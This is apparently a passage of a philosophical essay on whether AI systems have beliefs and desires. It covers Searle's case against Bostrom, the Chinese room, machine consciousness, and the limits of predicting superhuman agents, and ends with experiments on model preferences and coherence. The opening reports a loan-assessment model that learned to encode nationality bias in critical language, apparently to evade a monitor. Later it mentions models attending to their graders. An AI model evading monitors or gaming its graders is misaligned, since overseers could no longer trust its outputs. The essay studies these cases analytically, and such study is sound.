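Experiments can help to avoid both mistakes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by being plainly sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour. They think the same kind of test is necessary for a model that researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities,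 while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to use more critical language when summarising the cases of applicants with those nationalities. It may have been trying to fool the monitor or may have acquired a reflex.

The later experiment by Højmark and colleagues meets several of Summerfield and colleagues' demands. It has a clear hypothesis, a matched comparison and a harmless coding-style test, and the grader gap still grew.

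## Whether beliefs and desires require consciousness

The experiments on reward-seeking measured how a model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about its grader. John Searle would have denied that any such test could show that a model wants something. He held that only conscious beings, those that have experiences such as feeling thirsty or seeing red, really want anything. In 2014 he used this claim to argue that we needn't fear superintelligent computers.

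### Searle's argument against Bostrom

Searle made his argument in The New York Review of Books, in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. It starts from a distinction that Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014). *Observer-independent* things, such as mountains and molecules, exist regardless of what anyone thinks. *Observer-relative* things, such as money and marriage, exist only because people have certain attitudes. If everyone forgot what a banknote was for, it would still be paper but would no longer be money. But money isn't a matter of opinion, since anyone who thinks a ten-pound note is worth fifty pounds is wrong.

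Searle thought that computation by machines, like money, depends on observers. In a passage quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), he says that when he adds 2 and 2 himself, the computation is observer-independent. When his pocket calculator does the same sum, the electrical changes inside it are also observer-independent, but they count as addition only because a conscious being can interpret them that way.

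His argument against Bostrom runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer's electrical changes happen whatever anyone thinks, but they count as computation only relative to a conscious being who could interpret them.
2. So running a program doesn't by itself give a computer a mind or make it conscious.
3. Real beliefs and desires require consciousness.
4. So a superintelligent computer would have no beliefs, desires or other motivation.
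5. So it couldn't set out on its own to destroy us, and we are in no real danger of its doing so.

Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognised. He denied only that computers would do it from motives of their own.

The fourth step must also assume that a computer's hardware doesn't make it conscious. Searle accepted that hardware could do so in principle, even if a program couldn't. In an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, he said he didn't rule out conscious computers on the grounds that they have transistors instead of neurons. He compared the brain with the heart. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but an artificial heart does, even without muscle tissue. An artificial brain would have to reproduce whatever powers of a real brain cause consciousness, and nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry that would take. He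 therefore left open whether some machine might have desires, but denied that it could get them just by running a program.

### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument about computers, from 1980, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes out correct answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running the program can't give it understanding either.

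The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that people outside could ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers wouldn't describe the man or draw on his memories. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone other than him, so his failure to understand them doesn't show that nobody does. Cole's reply doesn't show that the room contains a second mind, but Searle's argument fails unless he can rule one out.

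Searle's argument is also about understanding a language, which may be possible without consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, someone could hold that a program creates understanding but not consciousness. A robot might also have a dog's beliefs and desires without understanding any language. Searle therefore needs a separate argument that beliefs and desires require consciousness.

### Whether computation depends on an observer

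In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. He later argued that even this is true only relative to an observer. As the philosopher Preston reconstructs the argument, we define computation in terms of syntax, the formal arrangement of symbols, but a thing's physical properties don't make it a symbol.

Whether a circuit computes AND or OR can depend on how we read its voltages, and nothing in the circuit favours either reading. One such circuit outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If we read high as 1 and low as 0, its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If we read high as 0 and low as 1, its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is OR.

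Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has revived this argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He calls computation "mapmaker-dependent" because a being that already has experiences must first divide continuous physical changes into a finite set of meaningful states. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) trace the idea back to Searle and others in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They think giving a computer a robot body wouldn't help, since its sensors would only turn light and pressure into more numbers.

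A functionalist can accept the point about the circuit. However we label the voltages, the output is high when both inputs are high, and would have been low if either input had been low. Beliefs may depend on causal facts like this one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes this approach to consciousness. It accepts that a lookup table isn't conscious merely because an observer can map it onto a mind, and considers how a system's internal states would respond to interventions. When the Othello researchers intervened on their network's activations, its moves changed, regardless of how anyone interpreted the activations.

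Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical facts don't settle what counts as a single state or where the system ends, so someone still has to decide. But a description can depend partly on us without our being free to choose it. Anatomists also have to decide where the heart ends, and Searle had no doubt that hearts really pump. Floridi made a related point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that whether something is food depends on the organism as well as the substance, yet sand is never food.

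If Searle was right that things compute only relative to an observer, that removes one reason for thinking that machines have minds, but it isn't a reason for thinking that they don't. A person still has beliefs when an observer interprets their brain as computing. Similarly, a machine might have beliefs because of its observer-independent properties, even if it computes only relative to us.

### Whether beliefs and desires must be conscious

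On Searle's view, a sleeper can still believe that Paris is the capital of France. In a formulation of this view that the philosopher Uriah Kriegel discusses, an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the sort of thing that *could* be conscious. The sleeper's belief meets this condition because she could wake up and think about Paris.

Searle defended this requirement by arguing that we always think of things in a particular way. A woman may want to meet the author of a novel but have no wish to meet her dentist, even though they are the same person. Searle thought that nothing about an unconscious brain state, described only as a brain state, could make it a desire to meet the author and not the dentist. In his view, it is a desire to meet the author because of the conscious thought it could produce.

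Functionalists distinguish desires by their effects and by how they combine with beliefs. A desire to meet the author would send the woman to a book signing, while a desire to meet her dentist would have her phone the surgery. A machine's internal states could differ in the same ways. Searle's critics also object that many theories of vision and language rely on mental processes that nobody could become aware of. Searle answered that these theories describe brain mechanisms that work *as if* they followed rules. His position is consistent, but psychologists would have to reinterpret much of their work to accept it, and the main support he offered was that he could see no other way to tell real mental states from imitations.

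### Schwitzgebel's belief*

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* gives consciousness a smaller role. On his dispositionalist account, which counts private reactions as well as behaviour, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. Something that behaved just as a believer would but felt nothing would be neither clearly a believer nor clearly a non-believer.

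He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether machines are conscious, and to need a way to talk about them in the meantime. He therefore defines *belief\**, pronounced "belief-star", as belief that may or may not involve consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on this when relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions, and does all this stably unless it receives contrary evidence.

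In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought the model probably had no belief* about this. But he found that models were already very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and he expected rapid change.

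The idea is more useful when applied to robots. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone secretly moves them. At pill time, the robot goes to the drawer, tells a colleague that the pills are there, finds the drawer empty, and asks who moved them. It is natural to explain this behavior by saying that the robot believed* the pills were in the drawer.

If the robot has no experiences, it doesn't feel surprise at the empty drawer or worry about the patient. This may not matter if we only want to know where it will look for the pills. But we also ask what people believe because we care about their inner lives. You may want to know whether your friend silently thinks your new boyfriend's dungarees are hideous, as well as what she will say about them.

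We could define desire* in the same way, as a state that guides a system towards an outcome without any longing, pleasure or disappointment. We could then predict a machine's behaviour from its beliefs* and desires* just as well as from real ones, provided they had the same effects on it. But frustrating a desire* wouldn't disappoint anyone, so it would be much harder to see how it could wrong the machine. Schwitzgebel thinks people will eventually drop the asterisk, and the meaning of "belief" will change. If so, we will need other words to ask whether a machine feels anything.

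### What researchers know about machine consciousness

Searle's conclusion about motivation also requires that superintelligent computers would not be conscious. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2025 that scientific and popular opinion strongly favoured the view that no artificial system was yet conscious in any meaningful way, but that this consensus might soon break down.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts. They distinguish five levels of description at which a system might meet the requirements for consciousness: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living thing, and its relations with its environment. They weight the evidence at each level by how likely that level is to be the one that matters for consciousness.

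Suppose, as a simplified example, that you are 80% confident that consciousness depends on computation and 20% confident that it depends on being alive. You also think there is a 50% chance that a particular model performs the right computations, and you are certain that it isn't alive. Your credence that the model is conscious should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. If you were instead 20% confident in the computational view and 80% confident in the biological one, it should be 0.1, although you would have learned nothing new about the model.

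Chandaria and colleagues' assessments of whether current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on assumptions of this kind and readings of the evidence. They warn that these figures show how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and aren't an established range of probabilities. Searle's confidence that computers aren't conscious therefore needs more support than the science now gives it.

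A superhuman system might be a stronger candidate for consciousness than present models. Chandaria and colleagues find that many features that theories associate with consciousness overlap with those needed for general intelligence. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, doubts that processing power alone would make a machine conscious. He points out that a mouse can feel fear and desire, while his much more sophisticated laptop apparently can't. On Lerchner's view, a machine's abilities are irrelevant, and it could be conscious only because of its physical constitution.

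### Danger without malice

Häggström argues in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* that a superintelligent computer could wipe us out even if Searle was right that it would have no real desires. He notes that Searle admitted that a program could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would need internal states that functioned like beliefs and desires. Häggström calls these "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", after philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. A person can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so the program could form the corresponding z-desire and act on it.

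His other example is a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Without being told to, it may come to place a high value on having both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns, when the pawns are arranged in a certain way. By Searle's standards, it has only a z-desire to move its rooks there, but it still moves them. Häggström sees no reason why a machine built to make paperclips couldn't similarly form a z-desire to get rid of people if they were likely to interfere.

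MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives an example of harm without malice in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. MIRI also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who explains how a system can do harm by pursuing its assigned objective too well. If a system controls ten quantities but its objective depends on only six, it will often push the other four to extremes when that helps with the six. One of those four might be something people need, such as clean air.

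Searle had anticipated a reply like this. He agreed that only behaviour matters if we want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess, but argued that if we are worried about a *maliciously motivated* superintelligence, the malice has to be real, which requires consciousness. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, answers that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. Self-driving cars can kill people, which is why their makers put so much work into safety.

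Searle's conditional is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom, who worried that a machine might treat people as obstacles or resources while pursuing some unrelated goal, not that it would be malicious. His definition of superintelligence left open whether it would be conscious. In a footnote, he wrote that a machine could have "true intentionality" (states that are really about things), but that this seemed irrelevant to his book.

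Levine, defending Searle, thinks that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our tables and chairs, because computers don't want anything either. But a chess program, unlike a table, selects its moves according to their likely results, so an opponent who relied on its having no desires would lose.

A better defence would be that a machine needs consciousness to plan well enough to threaten us. MIRI concedes that we can't rule this out. If it were true, unconscious machines would be safer because they would be less capable. But Searle can't easily use this defence, because he has admitted that a program could match all the outward behaviour a human brain produces.

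If Searle's premises are true, a superintelligent computer couldn't be malicious. It couldn't be kind or merciful either, which makes the conclusion less reassuring. If real intentions also require consciousness, the machine couldn't intend to destroy us. Whether it could commit murder may depend on whether it can have such intentions. But Searle's premises don't imply that we would be safe from it, or that it would harm us only if someone told it to.

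### Floridi on believers and disbelievers

Floridi criticises both sides of this debate in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* Singularitarians believe that artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that we have a primary duty to prevent this. AItheists, among whom he counts Searle, argue that computers can't think because they only manipulate symbols, and conclude there is nothing to worry about.

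Floridi agrees with Searle that computers don't think, but he doesn't agree that this makes them unimportant. A dishwasher doesn't have to think to wash dishes, and a phone can beat a chess master even though it is, in his words, "no cleverer than a toaster". People have also filled the world with devices and data that suit such machines. He thinks the serious risk is human misuse of the technology, and he considers concern about superintelligence "laughable".

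He was right that a bare possibility is a poor reason for worry. A relative you've never heard of could have just left you ten million dollars, but that's no reason to plan on the money. But his dishwasher example weakens his case against the Singularitarians. If machines can outperform us at one task after another without thinking, their inability to think doesn't limit how many tasks they can take over, and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires only that they outperform us.

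Floridi's remaining argument was that nobody had any idea how to begin building true AI, which was a judgment about the engineering of 2015. He bet that no program would win the top prize in a Turing test competition before July 2018. In such a test, judges converse with a program and a person and try to tell which is which. By 2022 language models were writing college essays and passing professional exams. This doesn't show that they think, but it weakens his reason for dismissing machines that could outperform us at almost everything.

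### Persons and appliances

The philosopher Alva Noë raised a different objection to Bostrom in *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, a 2015 essay for NPR. Bostrom had said that we must ensure superintelligent machines share our values. Noë replied that if machines can't have values, we are only talking about making appliances safe. If they can, he argued, it is because they have needs, understand them and can act on them. They would then be persons like us, and imposing our values on them would amount to slavery.

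Noë's two options leave out many cases. A cat has needs and acts on them, but few people think it is a person. A machine might have desires without experiences. It would then pursue goals but might have no welfare for us to harm. Schwitzgebel's in-between believers don't fit neatly into either one of Noë's options.

Noë's comparison to appliances also makes safety sound too easy. We can make a toaster safe because we know nearly everything it can do. A machine that finds its own means to a goal is much harder to make safe, and "giving it our values" may just mean building it so that it doesn't choose means we would find appalling. Someone who agrees with Searle that the machine has no real values can still want engineers to build it that way.

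If the machine would be a person, Noë's objection is more serious, but shaping someone's values isn't always slavery. Parents teach their children to be honest and kind, and we would think worse of them if they didn't. But they also expect their children to grow up, question what they were taught and leave home. A company that gave a conscious machine a lasting desire to serve its customers, and then sold its labour, would be much closer to what Noë had in mind.

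## What changes when the agent is more capable than its interpreter

An ordinary player can take the intentional stance towards a weak chess program by working out its best move. She can't do this with AlphaZero, because the best move is often one she would never find. The method therefore seems to fail for the machines that outperform us.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to write about a mind greater than a human one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell told him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who calls a character brilliant still has to think of the character's brilliant plan himself.

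### Losing the moves and keeping the outcome

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explains what he means when he calls Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a better player than some lesser grandmaster. He means that he expects Kasparov to win. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would name the best one he could see, which would be the same for both.

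His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they started. He does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight (a desire), can plan a route (a skill), and knows the streets (a stock of beliefs). The intentional stance still works here, but it predicts only that they will reach the airport, not how they will get there.

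As a program becomes better than we are at something, we grow less sure of what it will do and surer of the result. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty* and illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is. Now imagine a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you wrote down. At every turn you have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

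You would also react differently to surprising moves. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably bad and your prospects improve, whereas the same move from Deep Blue is probably better than you realized and your prospects get worse. Your beliefs about an agent's goal and ability therefore contain more than your predictions of its individual actions.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a system smarter than any person. Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could do so could make all the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. This proof doesn't cover predictions made from the design stance. If a chess program uses no randomness, an engineer can find its next move by running a second copy, without getting any better at chess. The proof applies to people who predict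 a move by working out for themselves why it is good, as the intentional stance in its original form requires.

### What a chess rating predicts

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a random guess at the next move will be right about 3% of the time. Suppose a weak player guesses her opponent's next move correctly one time in three. If we treat her guesses as independent, her chance of predicting all of her opponent's moves in a 40-move game is (1/3)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁹.

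Her chance of predicting the result is far better. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, and if one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players can each expect 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. At 800 points, 10^(−d/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weak player can seldom say what such an opponent will do next, but she can expect it to take about 99 points from 100 games.

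This works only when the gap is large. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. By the same formula, a player who averages 3.5 points out of 6 is only about 58 points stronger than the opponent, which is little help in predicting who will win any one game. Machines have since become far stronger than human players. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov says he doesn't think the best human players still play against machines: "It's useless because you know the outcome."

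An Elo rating is a good guide to a player's next result only while the player is trying to win. The formula uses only past results, so a sceptic could say that perhaps we predict AlphaZero's next result from its rating as we predict high tide from a table, without assuming that it wants to win. But if AlphaZero's developers retrained it to lose as quickly as possible, its old rating would no longer be a good guide, while anyone who knew its new goal would still predict the results correctly. We can also predict results from a goal without a record of past results. Yudkowsky would expect to reach the airport even if his friend had never driven there from that house.

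Outside chess, an interpreter may be unable to predict either a more capable agent's actions or some of their effects. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cold river water, but they wouldn't recognise the air conditioner as a good plan because they don't know the facts that make it work. If they trusted the designer's ability and knew what the designer wanted, they could still predict a cool house, but not the hot air blowing into the street or the demand for electricity. Knowing a superior agent's goal therefore helps us predict the outcomes the goal covers, but helps much less with the side effects.

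There are exceptions in simple domains. A superhuman machine could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this assumes the machine cannot affect anything beyond the game.

### Goals that fit the same behaviour

To predict that the driver will reach the airport, you have to know he means to go there, however well he drives. In chess the rules define winning, and we know AlphaZero's developers trained it to win. A more general machine might have goals that nobody chose, as o3's growing interest in its grader seems to show.

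We can sometimes recognise an agent's ability and understand some of its means without knowing its goal. In Arbital's example, people find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and that something very intelligent designed the machine, without knowing what it was for. In a comment that Yampolskiy reproduces, Bostrom hoped that we might forecast how a superintelligence will shape the world from the values of the people who build it, because they will influence its values, which will largely determine what it does. This works only if the machine ends up with the values its builders intended.

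Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what it wants. They were concerned with machines that try to learn what people want, but the mathematics is the same when people try to learn what machines want. They divide an agent into a *reward function* R, which represents its goals, and a *planner* p, which turns goals into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The agent's *policy* π is what it would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π.

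For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them fit. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. Applied to AlphaZero, this means that at least four descriptions fit every game it could ever play:

- It wants to win and is very good at choosing moves that achieve what it wants.
- It wants to lose and is so bad at getting what it wants that it always chooses the moves that defeat its purpose.
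- It wants nothing and makes these moves regardless.
- It wants only to make exactly these moves, and does.

Watching more games wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest theory, so Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second description is nearly as short as the first. Let −p be the planner that does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the change adds only two minus signs. Because of the same symmetry, a mouse that flees cheese got the same goal-directedness score as one that runs to it.

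For people, the sensible description may even be longer than the silly ones, because it has to include so many biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate their wishes from this bias, to the right degree for each product. The sensible description of an agent that made almost no mistakes wouldn't need a list of biases, so greater ability should remove this disadvantage. But a description in which the agent wants to win would still be tied with one in which it wants to lose.

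Nobody takes the second description of AlphaZero seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't recommend it. They conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen description is short. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes such assumptions openly. It estimates a language model's preferences within a single utility function, using choices from fifteen kinds of test, including ones about sharing money. No one test could reveal all the preferences, and the researchers assumed the function's form.

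Such assumptions are safest when we interpret beings like ourselves. I can tell that you took the wrong train by mistake because I have made similar mistakes. A machine's errors and reasons may be unlike mine. The proof covers only behaviour, so evidence from the machine's training and internal states can help. If researchers found that a network represented a lost position and reliably chose moves that led away from it, they would have good reason to doubt that it wanted to lose.

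### A blunder or a plan

Suppose the model arranging a trip to Paris books a ticket to Brussels. It may have made a mistake, or it may have learned of a strike and found that the route through Brussels is now faster. Arbital's advice about surprising moves supports the second explanation only if we already know that the model is very good at planning journeys. Surprise alone isn't evidence of superiority because, as Yudkowsky notes, a system that is worse than us overall can also be unpredictable if it searches among options we rarely consider.

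An interpreter who always gives the machine the benefit of the doubt will never discover that it is malfunctioning, since every failure will look like a plan too clever to understand. If she never does, she will cancel the Brussels ticket and strand the traveller. In chess, the result usually settles within hours whether a puzzling move was a mistake. An agent that manages a company or a research programme may not produce a clear result for years, and by then other causes will have affected it. The interpreter therefore needs checks that don't depend on the outcome, such as asking the machine for its reason and confirming that there is a strike.

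### Whether ability brings coherence

Greater ability can make an agent's beliefs and desires harder to discover. Arguably, it also makes the agent more likely to have them, or at least to behave as if it did.

The argument starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose a machine with a train ticket prefers Berlin to Rome, Paris to Berlin, and Rome to Paris, and will pay £1 to swap its ticket for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Rome and pays to exchange it for one to Berlin, then Paris, then Rome. It now has the ticket it started with and £3 less. Economists call this a *money pump*.

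Inconsistent probabilities have a similar cost. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked a model how likely it was that a share's return would fall in a certain range. It gave a probability of 0.4000 for the lower half of the range, 0.3833 for the upper half, and 0.8167 for the whole. If the model will bet at those odds, a trader can buy from it a bet that pays $1 on each half, for 78.33 cents in total, and sell it a bet that pays $1 on the whole range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the trader keeps 3.34 cents. A set of bets that exploits someone's probabilities to guarantee a profit is called a *Dutch book*.

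*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains several *representation theorems*, which link consistency to the appearance of belief and desire. Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against your probabilities if and only if they all fit a single probability distribution. According to other theorems, choices that satisfy certain rules of consistency are exactly those that would maximise some *utility function*, a numerical scale of how much the chooser values each outcome. An agent that meets both conditions, and combines its probabilities and utilities in the right way, acts as though it had definite degrees of belief and definite strengths of desire. If competition and training remove harmful inconsistencies, more capable machines should come closer to this ideal, and the intentional stance should fit them better than it fits us.

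An agent can avoid the loss without acquiring consistent preferences, which weakens the argument. The machine with the tickets could remember what it has already paid and refuse the third exchange. Or suppose it prefers Paris with breakfast to Paris without, but can't rank either against Rome. It might then swap Paris with breakfast for Rome, then Rome for Paris without breakfast, and end up worse off. It can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, without having to place all three options on a single scale.

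The theorems also depend on what we allow an agent to care about. If the machine that paid £3 to go in a circle enjoys exchanging tickets, it got what it wanted. Once we allow desires like that, every possible behaviour counts as consistent, including that of Dennett's lectern. The argument works only if we have already decided that the machine cares about destinations and money, which brings back the problem of finding out its goals.

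An agent can be perfectly consistent and still have false beliefs or bad goals. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. His probabilities are coherent, but he will lose everything. They also warn that a model's stated probabilities may not match its real beliefs, if it has any.

### Evidence from what models choose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable. They described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models repeatedly choose between two of these outcomes. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that tended to answer "A" regardless of the outcomes would appear indifferent.

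The researchers then assigned each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows the model's choices to waver. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ uses the normal curve to convert the scaled difference into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. The choices are more coherent when a single set of these numbers predicts them more accurately.

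Larger models had more coherent preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the one with the tickets, compared with a quarter for random preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

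Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems in a meaningful sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found more mixed results when it tested models on the standard rules for choosing between gambles. As Andrews summarises the findings, violations were widespread, but models that reasoned more before answering broke the rules much less.

A more basic doubt is whether a model's choice between "A" and "B" reveals anything that motivates it to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated the earlier procedure and found equally coherent preferences, which predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt told the model that if its work was judged best, a sponsor would fund a particular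 outcome. In one version the outcome was among those the model had ranked highest, and in the other it was among the lowest. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each one.

*Do LLMs have desires* reports that work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work written after a plea to try harder won 76.8% of the time. The stated consequences also had an effect in some cases, as the work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something plainly harmful. But even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than no prize at all.

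Readers of that summary suggested the models might have realised the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did have an effect, and that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. Another reader asked how people would behave in the same test, which nobody has measured. Many human writers would probably produce much the same translation whichever charity stood to gain. We know they care about charities because they also give money, vote and volunteer. Zhou and Ackerman mention a related study that found something similar in models. The models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had little consistent effect on how well they worked.

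The result is still a serious problem for the claim that these utilities are desires in the dispositional sense, because the models had an easy way to help bring about outcomes they preferred and didn't use it. Nora would hardly desire tea if she always chose it on questionnaires but never walked to the kettle. Ackerman and Zhou think we should assume these models have no desires unless there is evidence that they do. That goes further than their experiment supports, since it tested only one kind of preference and one kind of effort. In their grader experiment, Højmark and colleagues found a preference that did change what a model wrote.

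The evidence about beliefs supports the same conclusion as Mazeika and colleagues' results, though less strongly. Andrews and Sarkar measured the incoherence of 15 models by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against each one. This profit ranged from 0.2% of the total stake for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. The more coherent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts. But all of them were incoherent to some degree, and in further tests the best one became less coherent as the questions became more closely connected. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make its incoherence ten times worse.

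### Hot messes

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that intelligence makes agents less coherent, an idea he called the *hot mess theory* of intelligence. He asked one group of people to rank various AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherent their behaviour was. The ones that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second.

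The survey measured impressions, but they are easy to understand. In a discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one commenter agrees that Google is less coherent than it was with fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. A baby does few things, nearly all of which help get it fed or put to sleep, while an adult has many projects with no common purpose. These examples may show only that capable agents want many things. A person who loves both acrobatics and mathematics has more desires than a baby, but we don't usually find those desires harder to believe in.

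Incoherence in this sense also needn't make an agent weak. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If its total capability doubles while that fraction falls from 60% to 40%, the agent becomes a third more effective.

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein and others turned the idea into an experiment. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into *bias*, its tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and *variance*, its tendency to go wrong in different ways, so that error = bias² + variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias, so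 its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues gave several models the same questions at least 30 times each, on science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more its errors varied. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were noticeably less consistent. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest. The researchers infer that advanced AI will fail more often through accidents than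 by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A superhuman machine that achieved its goals almost every time would still score close to 1 if its rare failures were random. A rock, which always does the same thing, would score 0. A reply from the researchers' side accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. It also agrees that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

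These experiments are compatible with the ones on utilities because the two sets measure different things. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes in a long programming task. A strong chess program that occasionally blundered at random would still be best described as wanting to win, and someone taking the intentional stance would still predict the results of its games.

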